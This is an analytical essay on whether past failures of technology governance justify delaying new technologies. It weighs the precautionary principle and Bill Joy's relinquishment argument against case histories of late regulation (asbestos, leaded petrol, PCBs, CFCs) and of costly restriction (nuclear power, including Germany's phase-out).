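# Does the historical record of technology governance justify delaying transformative technologies?

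## The argument for delay and the five claims it depends on

Some writers on technology policy argue that societies governed past technologies badly, that the next ones will be more dangerous, and that societies should therefore delay them until governance improves. Whether they are right matters because these technologies could also cure diseases and raise incomes, and people would go without those benefits during the delay.

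Technology governance, as the OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) uses the term, is the exercise of political, economic and administrative authority over how a technology develops, spreads and operates. It works through laws, agencies, norms and agreements. A transformative technology is one that can change growth, health or security across a whole society, as the steam engine and electricity did, so it can also do harm on that scale. Delay means any deliberate postponement of research, development or use, from a pause of weeks to an indefinite ban.

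Regulators can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a real hazard that they missed or acted on too late. Asbestos is a standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators disregarded the danger while proof of a link to lung disease was missing, and that when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A false positive is a regulation against a hazard that later evidence shows did not exist.

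Two fields study how to do better. Risk governance deals with how societies identify, assess, manage and communicate risks when authority lies with many parties. IRGC (2017), a non-profit council that advises policymakers, separates understanding a risk from deciding what to do about it, and accepts that people may reasonably run a risk for its benefits. Technology assessment tries to work out a technology's social, economic, environmental and legal consequences early enough to guide policy. It became an official activity in the 1970s with the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and European parliaments later set up their own offices. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on which risks societies have managed well and badly, concludes that formal assessment has rarely informed collective decisions in advance, which was its purpose.

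### Why rules tend to arrive late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society could still change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

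The cost rises because the technology becomes entrenched. Firms invest in it, customers arrange their lives around it, and all of them then have something to lose. Collingridge described one version of this in electricity planning, which he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast generous growth in demand, because running short looks like the worst mistake they could make, and they build supply to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast appears to have been right all along. Collingridge thought the trouble worst where a technology came in large units, took years to build, tied up a lot of capital and needed its own infrastructure. Nuclear power and the US space shuttle were among his cases. (His remedy was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct, which is not the same as waiting.)

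The dilemma gives a reason to expect late regulation, but taken literally it would make good governance impossible, which is too strong. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but that control did catch up. Civil aviation has been extremely safe for decades. Data are needed to establish how often regulation is late and how much harm the lateness does.

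A related idea is the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, give several causes. Developers know more about their products than regulators do. Companies attract the people governments need by paying higher salaries. Interest groups slow new policy by lobbying to keep their existing subsidies and tax loopholes. Clarke and Whittlestone also include Collingridge's dilemma, since keeping pace requires foresight. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, adds a social cause in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018): people absorb new tools quickly and soon expect better ones.

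Delay addresses the pacing problem more directly than it addresses the Collingridge dilemma. If institutions are too slow, delaying a technology gives them time to catch up. If regulators don't know what harms the technology will cause, time alone may do little. On Collingridge's account, people discover many of a technology's harms by using it at scale, which a delay prevents.

### Precaution, weak and strong

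People usually justify acting under uncertainty by appealing to the precautionary principle. It has many versions, with very different requirements.

The weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which came out of a United Nations conference. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The strong form comes from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists tried to define the principle. Their version says people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

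The Rio wording removes one excuse for doing nothing. It does not favour delay over other measures, such as monitoring or liability rules, and it includes a cost test. The Wingspread wording comes much closer to a default of waiting, because it keeps a technology off the market until there is enough evidence of safety. Critics object that nobody can prove a new technology perfectly safe, so such a rule would stop all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misreading, because the proponent only has to reach some threshold of evidence short of certainty. That reply is fair, but how much delay the rule would cause then depends on the threshold, which the Wingspread statement does not specify.

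Some defenders of precaution go further and argue that regulators should prefer false positives to false negatives, because wrongly believing that a substance is safe can be disastrous. Scientists, by contrast, would ordinarily rather miss a real effect for a while than accept a false one.

Defenders of the principle rely heavily on past cases in which governments ignored early warnings. The encyclopedia describes these cases as a sort of "inductive evidence" that current practice needs reform. But induction needs a fair sample, and a list of warnings that came true leaves out the false alarms.

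### Joy's case for relinquishment

Scientists called for pauses well before anyone wrote the principle down. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two such calls. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. In the mid-1970s the biologist Paul Berg and others called for a voluntary moratorium (a delay declared to be temporary) on research that combined DNA from different organisms.

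Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a much broader case in *Wired* in April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) proposed "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy rejected defensive shields because they would be too slow to build and about as dangerous as the threats. He also rejected fleeing into space because it would leave most people behind and might carry the problem along.

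The historical part of the essay is about the atomic bomb. Work on the bomb continued after Germany's surrender removed the original reason for building it. A plan for international control reached the United Nations in 1946 and failed, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both powers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy wrote that "we didn't do well then" and expected the new technologies to be even harder to control. They can copy themselves, so one accident becomes many. They need no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups could develop them. And companies develop them for profit, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons in secret.

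Joy cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons and the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as evidence that relinquishment was possible. But he conceded that checking compliance across commercial industries would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also acknowledged the technologies' benefits, including cures for most diseases and longer lives, but replied that people's material needs are limited.

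That reply is weak, since a cure for a fatal disease is hardly a surplus material good. The historical evidence is also limited because it comes almost entirely from weapons. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology compares nuclear secrecy with other cases and reaches a more mixed conclusion. According to the essay, the DNA research ended up under responsible rules after two years of argument involving both scientists and city councils, while the polygraph, an unreliable lie detector, spread through American workplaces with little oversight.

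*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000), a quick reply to Joy, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Decades earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had doubted that anyone could prohibit technology at all. Matthijs Maas is less sure of that, and argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held back, because failures of arms control are memorable while weapons that nobody built are mostly forgotten.

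### The five claims

Joy's essay and its critics disagree about several separate things at once. Written out as premises, the argument for delay makes five claims:

1. The record is poor: societies have governed risky technologies badly, and mainly by doing too little or acting too late.
2. The record applies to the new technology: whatever caused the past failures is present again, in at least the same strength.
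3. Governance will improve during the delay, by enough to matter.
4. The delay will hold: the people who could build or use the technology will actually wait.
5. The gain exceeds the cost: the harm that better governance prevents is greater than the harm that waiting does.

Therefore the technology should wait.

If any one of the five claims is false, the historical record no longer supports delay. A delay might still be right for some other reason, for instance because engineers expect to find a technical fix within the year, but the case would then rest on their forecast rather than on history.

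In his essay, Joy discusses the historical record, its relevance, enforcement and, briefly, the benefits that would be lost, but he writes very little about whether governance would improve in the meantime. The case for a permanent ban doesn't need that claim, because the ban wouldn't be lifted if governance improved. It does need a stronger argument that the lost benefits are worth giving up, since society would give them up permanently.

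The argument also needs all five claims to be true together, which can be much less likely than any one of them being true. Someone who thinks each claim is 80 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The claims are not independent, however, and the claim that the record is poor counts against the claim that the delay will hold. A worldwide delay is itself a demanding piece of technology governance, so a worse record gives less reason to trust the same institutions to run it.

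An advocate of delay could try to avoid weighing the losses it would cause by using the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely the outcomes are. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose proposal is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows the rule only under three strict conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence; the options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes that are also realistic; and the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees. Joy in effect asserts the third condition in his remark about material needs. That condition is hard to accept for a technology that could prevent many deaths, so the advocate would still have to weigh the losses from delay.

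### An invented example

Suppose a company breeds a soil microbe that lets wheat and maize take nitrogen from the air. Farmers would need no fertiliser, and in poor regions the larger harvests would prevent 30,000 deaths a year. The microbe might also spread to wild land, pollute rivers with nitrogen and wreck fisheries that millions of people depend on. Nobody could recall it. Twelve governments consider delaying its release for ten years while they set up an agency to test and track such organisms.

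The record might not be poor. For example, historians might review fifty years of decisions on farm organisms and find that regulators stopped eight of the nine dangerous ones before sale, but also blocked forty that later proved harmless. Most of the errors would then be false positives, which would be a reason to change how regulators decide, but not a reason to wait longer.

A poor record might also not carry over to a new technology. This could happen if all the bad failures involved chemicals whose harm took thirty years to appear and had no known mechanism, while the new technology's risk was excess nitrogen in rivers. That damage is familiar, and water samples would show it within a season. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have done best with risks like this, where the technology is new but the way it does harm is well understood. They have struggled more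 when the mechanism had yet to be discovered, as with the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, which were once thought benign.

Governance might not improve during the delay, in which case the delay only postpones the danger. With no product on the market, the agency would have nothing to inspect and voters wouldn't be asking about it. Legislatures could spend the money elsewhere, and the company, with nothing to sell, could dismiss its safety staff. Farmers would then plant the microbe in the eleventh year under the same rules that existed in the first year.

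Some governments might not keep to the delay. Suppose eleven do, but a twelfth lets a local firm sell treated seed, and the microbe spreads across borders on its own. The eleven still end up with polluted rivers, and they have given up the early harvests and any influence over how the firm designed its product.

Last, the delay might work as planned and still lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the new agency would cut the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a disaster would kill 10 million people. The delay would then save an expected 0.01 × 10 million, or 100,000 lives, but ten years without the larger harvests would lead to 10 × 30,000, or 300,000 deaths. If a disaster would kill 100 million, the delay would save an expected million lives, far more than the 300,000 lost. The break-even point is a disaster that kills 30 million, and it is hard to see how anyone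 in the twelve governments could know whether a disaster would kill more or fewer people than that.

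## Collecting the cases where regulation came too late

The best-known collection of cases in which governments regulated too late is *Late lessons from early warnings*, by the European Environment Agency, a European Union body that supplies policymakers with environmental information. The first volume, published in 2001, has 14 cases, covering hazards including asbestos, radiation, overfishing, antibiotics in animal feed and mad cow disease (BSE). The second, published in 2013, adds 20 more.

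The editors asked each author in the first volume the same four questions. When did the first credible scientific warning appear? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, about the risk, and when? What were the costs and benefits, and who bore them? What lessons might help with future decisions? According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the volume's closing analysis, authors had most trouble with the question about costs and benefits, partly because most were technical specialists rather than economists. The dates in the collection are therefore more reliable than the estimates of harm.

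The editors picked well-known hazards about which enough was known to judge how governments had handled them. They also picked authors who had been directly involved in the cases. Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer, had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole. Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The chapters are well informed as a result, but the agency acknowledged that the authors held strong views.

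For the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editors took advice from several bodies, including the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational and environmental health researchers, and gave authors seven questions instead of four. The two volumes together contain 34 cases, but not all of them are histories of late regulation. Nine of the new chapters are, covering hazards such as leaded petrol and second-hand tobacco smoke. Most of the others deal with ecosystems or with questions that were still open, such as whether mobile phones cause brain tumours, and one deals with false alarms. Because the editors mostly looked for hazards that had turned out to be real, the collection can show how regulation comes too late but not how often this happens.

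### How long the gaps were

In many of the 2001 cases, effective action came years or decades after the first warning, and in some it came more than a century later. Researchers had shown by 1897 that benzene was a powerful bone marrow poison, but governments made little progress in limiting the damage until the 1960s and 1970s. The editors thought such delays were less surprising before people began to state the case for precaution explicitly in the 1970s, but they found few clear examples of precautionary action after that either.

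The gap between warning and action depends heavily on which warning and which action one counts. The table gives two end points for each of four cases, with the years since the warning in brackets.

| Case | Early warning | First lasting restriction | Ban, phase-out or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, UK dust rules (33) | 1998–99, UK and EU bans (about 100) |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1970s, US phase-down (about 50) | 2005, end of the European phase-out period (83) |
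| PCBs | 1937 | 1972, Swedish ban on open uses (35) | 1979, end of US production (42) |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1977, US ban in aerosols (3) | 1987, Montreal Protocol (13) |

### Asbestos

Manufacturers put asbestos, a fire-resistant fibrous mineral, into insulation, brake linings and building materials. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first warning to Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 she reported that the dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and had injured workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 with lung disease who said everyone else from his original workroom had died at about thirty. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more care to control dust. Nobody checked what the patient had said about his colleagues, and the inquiry did not list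 asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

Insurers reacted sooner, and by 1918 some American and Canadian companies were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government eventually ordered a proper study, which in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of workers with at least 20 years in the job and in none with less than four. In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust controls. They applied only to parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not cover the people who installed the material. The authorities also hardly enforced them, bringing only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

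The evidence linking asbestos to cancer came later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory, whose directors had tried to stop him publishing. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma after tracing earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases. Some victims' only exposure had been playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, but Britain and the EU did not adopt full bans until 1998 and 1999.

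Part of the reason is what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories were gradually reducing dust in the meantime. Whenever evidence about the old conditions emerged, a company could reply that the new conditions were safe, and nobody could disprove this for another few decades. Murray had offered the same reassurance in 1906.

Forecasts from around 2000 put future asbestos deaths in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 over 35 years. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims, or about 65 per cent. The Dutch estimate is a better measure of the harm caused by the delay because it leaves out harm that a 1965 ban would have come too late to prevent.

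The hundred-year gap somewhat overstates the failure. Deane's observations justified controlling the dust and surveying workers' deaths, both possible at the time, but hardly justified a ban, especially since asbestos prevented fires. The case for a ban rests mainly on the cancer evidence of 1955 to 1964 and on the substitutes that existed for most uses by the 1970s. Measured from 1964, the ban still came about 35 years late.

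### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, chief chemist at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped it from igniting too early in the engine. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger to the public. Midgley answered that the company had considered it very seriously and, though it had no experimental data, was confident that the average street would be free of lead.

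General Motors then paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and two partners set up to make the additive, gained the right to comment on and approve drafts before publication. In the autumn of 1924, five workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within about a week, and at least six more died at two other sites. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau published its conclusion that the public was in no danger. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had used too few animals for too short a time.

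At a conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the immediate outcome was a temporary ban on sales in the United States. The ban came within three years of the first warning, but sales resumed, and for several decades almost all the research came from industry or from scientists it paid. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

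In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people's bodies held hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution, a level that the industry had been describing as normal. The US Environmental Protection Agency then ordered a phased reduction of lead in gasoline, which companies fought as far as the Supreme Court and lost. Health was not the only reason to remove the lead, which also ruined the platinum in the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to clean up exhaust. It is hard to say how much longer removal would have taken on the health evidence alone.

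At its mid-1970s peak, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in the United States and Europe. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, reports that average blood lead in American surveys fell closely in line with leaded petrol use after 1976. Even low exposure can reduce children's intelligence and attention, and the damage is mostly permanent. The total harm is harder to quantify than that of asbestos because much of it is small losses to a great many people, few of whom would ever have been diagnosed.

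### PCBs

Polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, are synthetic chemicals that insulate well and withstand heat. Manufacturers produced them in bulk from 1929, first mainly for electrical equipment and later for paints, sealants and copying paper. In their European Environment Agency chapter on PCBs, Janna Koppe and Jane Keys describe a cluster of illness that killed three workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York in 1936. Cecil Drinker, a Harvard researcher, found severe liver damage in rats he had exposed to the chemicals. In 1937 he presented his results at a meeting that included Monsanto, the US producer, and officials of the Public Health Service. The president of Halowax closed the meeting by stressing the need to avoid "mob hysteria" among the workmen. Drinker published his results, but policymakers generally took no notice.

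Nobody looked for PCBs in the wider environment until a Swedish chemist, Søren Jensen, came across them by accident. In 1966 he found unknown molecules in sea eagles, and by 1969 he had shown that they were PCBs and had spread through much of the Baltic's wildlife. In 1968, some 1,800 people in Japan fell ill after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs. Monsanto publicly denied that PCBs were highly toxic, but in an internal plan of 1969 it acknowledged that the contamination affected the whole United States and parts of Europe. It ruled out stopping production because profits would cease and legal liability would soar.

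Governments then restricted PCBs in stages. Sweden banned open uses such as paint in 1972, and the industrial democracies of the OECD agreed on a similar step in 1973. The US Congress legislated in 1976 and American production ended in 1979, although some eastern European countries kept producing PCBs on a large scale until the mid-1980s. The early rules exempted closed equipment such as transformers, probably because replacing it was difficult and expensive. World production, excluding the Soviet Union and China, had reached 1.5 million tonnes by 1988, and much of that has escaped to places where nobody can recover it. A second mass poisoning, in Taiwan in 1979, affected 2,000 people. A quarter of the children born to poisoned mothers died before age four. Koppe and Keys think the total effects can only be guessed at.

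They also argue that precaution in the 1930s would have prevented the whole toxic legacy, which seems too strong. The evidence then concerned heavily exposed workers who had also handled related chemicals, and the natural response would have been to protect workers. Little in it suggested that PCBs would turn up in Arctic fish. The agency's editors reply that what was known from the start about how long PCBs last was warning enough. That is reasonable, but a regulator acting on persistence alone would also have had to restrict many other durable chemicals, some of them harmless. The case against governments and Monsanto is much stronger from 1969 onwards.

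### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Midgley also recommended chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants in 1929. They were non-toxic and did not burn. Farman thinks that even a risk assessment in 1965 would have found no known grounds for concern. But the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from that light.

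In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the chain reaction by which chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. In 1980 the European Community froze production capacity, which had little effect because most plants were running well below capacity. Du Pont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but denied until 1986 that such evidence existed.

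Treaty negotiations moved slowly. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained only promises to cooperate on research and to adopt controls if they proved justified. Two months later, Farman and two colleagues reported ozone losses over Antarctica that were far worse than any model had predicted. NASA's satellite had recorded very low values earlier, but its software had flagged them as suspect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and strengthened it repeatedly over the next decade.

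Sources disagree about whether the Montreal Protocol was precautionary. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), from an environmental policy institute, describes the protection of the ozone layer as a spectacular application of the principle. Farman argues that the protocol came too late to be precautionary. In his view, only the aerosol measures of 1977 to 1980 were, because governments took them before the evidence was compelling. Both views have some merit, since scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the cause when governments signed the protocol, but the damage was already plain.

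The wait was harmful because CFCs last so long. CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so about 37 per cent of what is emitted remains after a century. Farman's chapter estimated that ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would return to their late-1970s level between 2050 and 2060, and the protocol as first signed did not guarantee that they would return at all. Even so, according to Farman's chapter, ending production averted much more skin cancer than ozone loss is now likely to cause.

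### Ignorance, or failure to act

The agency's editors distinguish two kinds of ignorance. Institutional ignorance means that somebody knows about the hazard but the people deciding what to do do not. When BSE appeared in British cattle, for example, the agriculture ministry took about 17 months to tell the health department. The remedy is better communication. Societal ignorance means that nobody knows about the hazard. The editors consider this harder to address, and recommend research, along with technologies and policies that people can change when surprises come.

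CFCs before 1974 are the clearest of the four cases of societal ignorance. The European Environment Agency puts mesothelioma before 1959 in the same category in its table of conclusions. PCBs are a mixed case. The danger to workers was largely a matter of institutional ignorance between 1937 and the late 1960s, since industry knew far more than most policymakers, while nobody yet knew that PCBs spread through food chains.

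Many cases fit neither category, because decision-makers were warned and did not act. The reports of Britain's women factory inspectors circulated widely among politicians. Clark took his warning about lead directly to the Public Health Service. The 2001 preface, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Its plausible explanation is that preventing a hazard soon imposes visible costs on identifiable firms, whereas the harm from doing nothing is vaguer, comes later and is spread over many people.

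Delay does little when the authorities already have a warning and are ignoring it. If the United States had delayed leaded petrol for ten years in 1925, Americans would have avoided ten years of exposure. But if nothing else had changed by 1935, the same companies would have been paying for the research and the same officials would have been relying on it. The real moratorium of 1925 ended this way. Henderson had wanted stricter conditions, with the additive kept off the market until there was absolute proof that it posed no danger to the public, and the investigation paid for by someone other than General Motors.

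Delaying PCBs would have helped only if someone had used the time to tell policymakers what the industry knew and to study where the chemicals went. CFCs are the strongest case for delay, since atmospheric science did advance. Yet some of the crucial research depended on CFCs being in use. Lovelock could measure them in the air because companies had been releasing them for decades. Chemists had shown in the laboratory in 1907 and 1934 that chlorine helps break down ozone, but there is no sign that this influenced anyone working on CFCs in the 1960s.

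### What the agency recommended

The editors drew twelve lessons from the first volume. They overlap, but most of them fall fairly naturally under one main concern.

| Main concern | Lessons |
|---|---|
| Timing | Act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, and avoid "paralysis by analysis" |
| Monitoring | Fund long-term monitoring and research; look for blind spots; check how people use a technology in practice |
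| Incentives | Scrutinise claimed benefits as well as risks; reduce institutional obstacles to learning and action |
| Independence | Keep regulators independent of interested parties |
| Breadth of appraisal | Allow for ignorance; work across disciplines; compare alternatives; use local knowledge; consider different groups' values |

Only one lesson is mainly about timing, and it is that governments should respond to warnings sooner, not that inventors should bring out technologies later. Monitoring also affects timing, since it can produce warnings earlier. The lessons on incentives go further than their titles suggest. In the lesson on claimed benefits, the editors argue for taxes and liability rules that would make companies pay for the damage they do. Asbestos was cheap partly because its price left out the cost of the disease, which held back safer substitutes. In the lesson on institutional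 obstacles, the editors blame election and business cycles for favouring short-term savings over health decades later. Governments could adopt any of these measures without delaying a technology.

The editors wrote that taking surprise seriously "does not mean resorting to blanket opposition to innovation". They accepted that a society may sometimes have to end work in a particular field, but pointed out that restrictions on asbestos, PCBs and CFCs had encouraged companies to invent replacements. In their conclusions, they also warned that too much precaution deprives societies of useful innovations and lines of research.

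## Collecting the cases where a technology was held back at a cost

When a government restricts a useful technology too heavily, people rarely trace the resulting deaths to the restriction. If a patient dies a year before regulators approve a drug that could have helped, the death is attributed to the disease rather than the delay. Estimates of these losses therefore depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the restriction, and much of the disagreement about the estimates is about those assumptions.

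The research group AI Impacts has begun a small collection of such cases through its "technological temptations" project, which looks for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to develop or use but held back from. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the first case studies, which Jeffrey Heninger wrote on nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and solar geoengineering. Korzekwa puts the value at stake at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but describes some of the conclusions as very speculative. Because Heninger looked specifically for restraint, this collection, like the European Environment Agency's, can't show how often such cases occur.

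A case counts against regulators only if the technology was safe enough to use and regulation caused the delay. It also matters who the delay harmed, since that affects whether anyone had a reason to complain. Few of the cases below are strictly false positives, because the hazards were real. The complaint is usually that the restriction did more harm than the hazard would have done.

### Nuclear power becomes more expensive

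Products usually get cheaper to make as more of them are made. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated it for reactors in seven countries that together had built 58 per cent of the world's power reactors. Until the late 1960s, American reactors became 23 per cent cheaper to build with each doubling of the world's cumulative capacity. The rate then fell to minus 94 per cent, so each doubling of capacity almost doubled the cost. Costs began rising in the other countries two to four years later, though less steeply. South Korea started building in 1972 at high cost but has since achieved a learning rate of 33 per cent, so the technology did not make rising costs inevitable.

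Lang then estimated what would have happened if the world had kept building nuclear reactors. In the more conservative scenario, countries keep adding 30 gigawatts of reactors a year after 1985, roughly the rate of the mid-1980s, and the extra electricity replaces 69,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) from coal by 2015. At 60 deaths per TWh of coal, that avoids about 4.2 million deaths. In the more optimistic scenario, construction keeps accelerating as it did between 1960 and 1976, and nuclear power replaces gas as well as coal, which avoids 9.5 million deaths.

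Lang's figure of 4.2 million depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Kharecha and Sato (2019), in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, mention an earlier global figure of about 29 deaths per TWh of coal, which would reduce Lang's figure to 2 million. The bolder scenario is also economically implausible. If the old learning rate had continued at that pace of construction, an American reactor would have cost $177 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of about $3,900, which is unlikely to cover the steel, concrete and labour.

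Nuclear power was almost certainly safe enough compared with coal. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 study by the US National Research Council, which found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more premature deaths a year. Death counts miss some of what people fear from reactors, such as the long-term displacement of tens of thousands of people around Fukushima. A more awkward problem is that the safety record comes from reactors built under strict rules. Looser rules would have made reactors cheaper but might also have led to more accidents, a possibility that Lang's estimates leave out.

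The timing suggests that regulation contributed a lot to the rising costs. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American licensing records, finds a turning point in regulatory and political scrutiny around 1970, and longer waits for operating licences where state governments were more involved. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, treats rule changes during construction as the most important factor. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Reactors under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

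Other evidence indicates that regulation only partly explains the rise in costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examined 50 years of American data and found that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one. According to MIT News, it also found that changes in safety rules were one of many causes. IFP, a think tank, notes that 72 per cent of the increase in that study came from indirect costs such as engineers and managers, and thinks growing regulation explains much of the extra labour. Korzekwa's claim that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold is therefore too strong. Regulation probably caused a large part of the increase, but these studies don't establish how large.

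Competitors also contributed to the slowdown. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the years after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when construction of nuclear plants fell sharply in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional campaigns, and recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in construction led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, but warn readers not to take the figure literally. If each death meant ten lost years, that would be about 32 million deaths, more than three times Lang's higher estimate.

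Their study also found that caution harmed safety. Because few new reactors were coming online, owners ran old ones past their planned retirement dates, and old reactors have more accidents.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Germany provides cleaner evidence than the long American slowdown because the government clearly caused the closures. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it shut about half the country's nuclear capacity and set a date for closing the rest. These were working reactors rather than a new technology, but closing reactors does the same kind of harm to health as not building them.

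*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used a machine learning model, trained on hourly data from German power plants, to predict what each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. It put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) adds that wholesale electricity prices rose, so households and businesses bore some of the cost too.

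Kharecha and Sato used a simpler method. They multiplied the fall in nuclear output since 2010 by the difference between the death rates of coal and nuclear power to estimate how many people would have lived if the country had cut coal instead. An earlier version of the Jarvis study, reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, also gave a death toll, as has the campaign group WePlanet (2026).

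| Estimate | What it compares | Deaths | Deaths per TWh of coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Sato, Germany, 2011–17 | Actual output with an equal cut in coal instead | 4,600 (2,300–5,980) | 14 |
| Working paper in the Washington Examiner, Germany | Actual output with reactors kept open | 1,100 a year | Not used; modelled from pollution |
| WePlanet, Germany | Actual output with no closures | 24,000 | About 30, implied by 800 TWh lost |
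| Kharecha and Sato, Japan, 2011–17 | Actual output with an equal cut in coal instead | 21,000 (10,500–27,300) | 12 |
| Kharecha and Sato, Japan, 2011–17 | Extra coal and gas burned since 2010 | 2,300 (1,150–2,990) | 12 |

WePlanet's figure is the highest of the estimates for Germany, partly because it covers more years and implies about twice as many deaths per unit of coal power as Kharecha and Sato assumed. Kharecha and Sato's figure is probably the better guide, because it starts from estimates of pollution deaths in Germany, where power plants are fairly clean.

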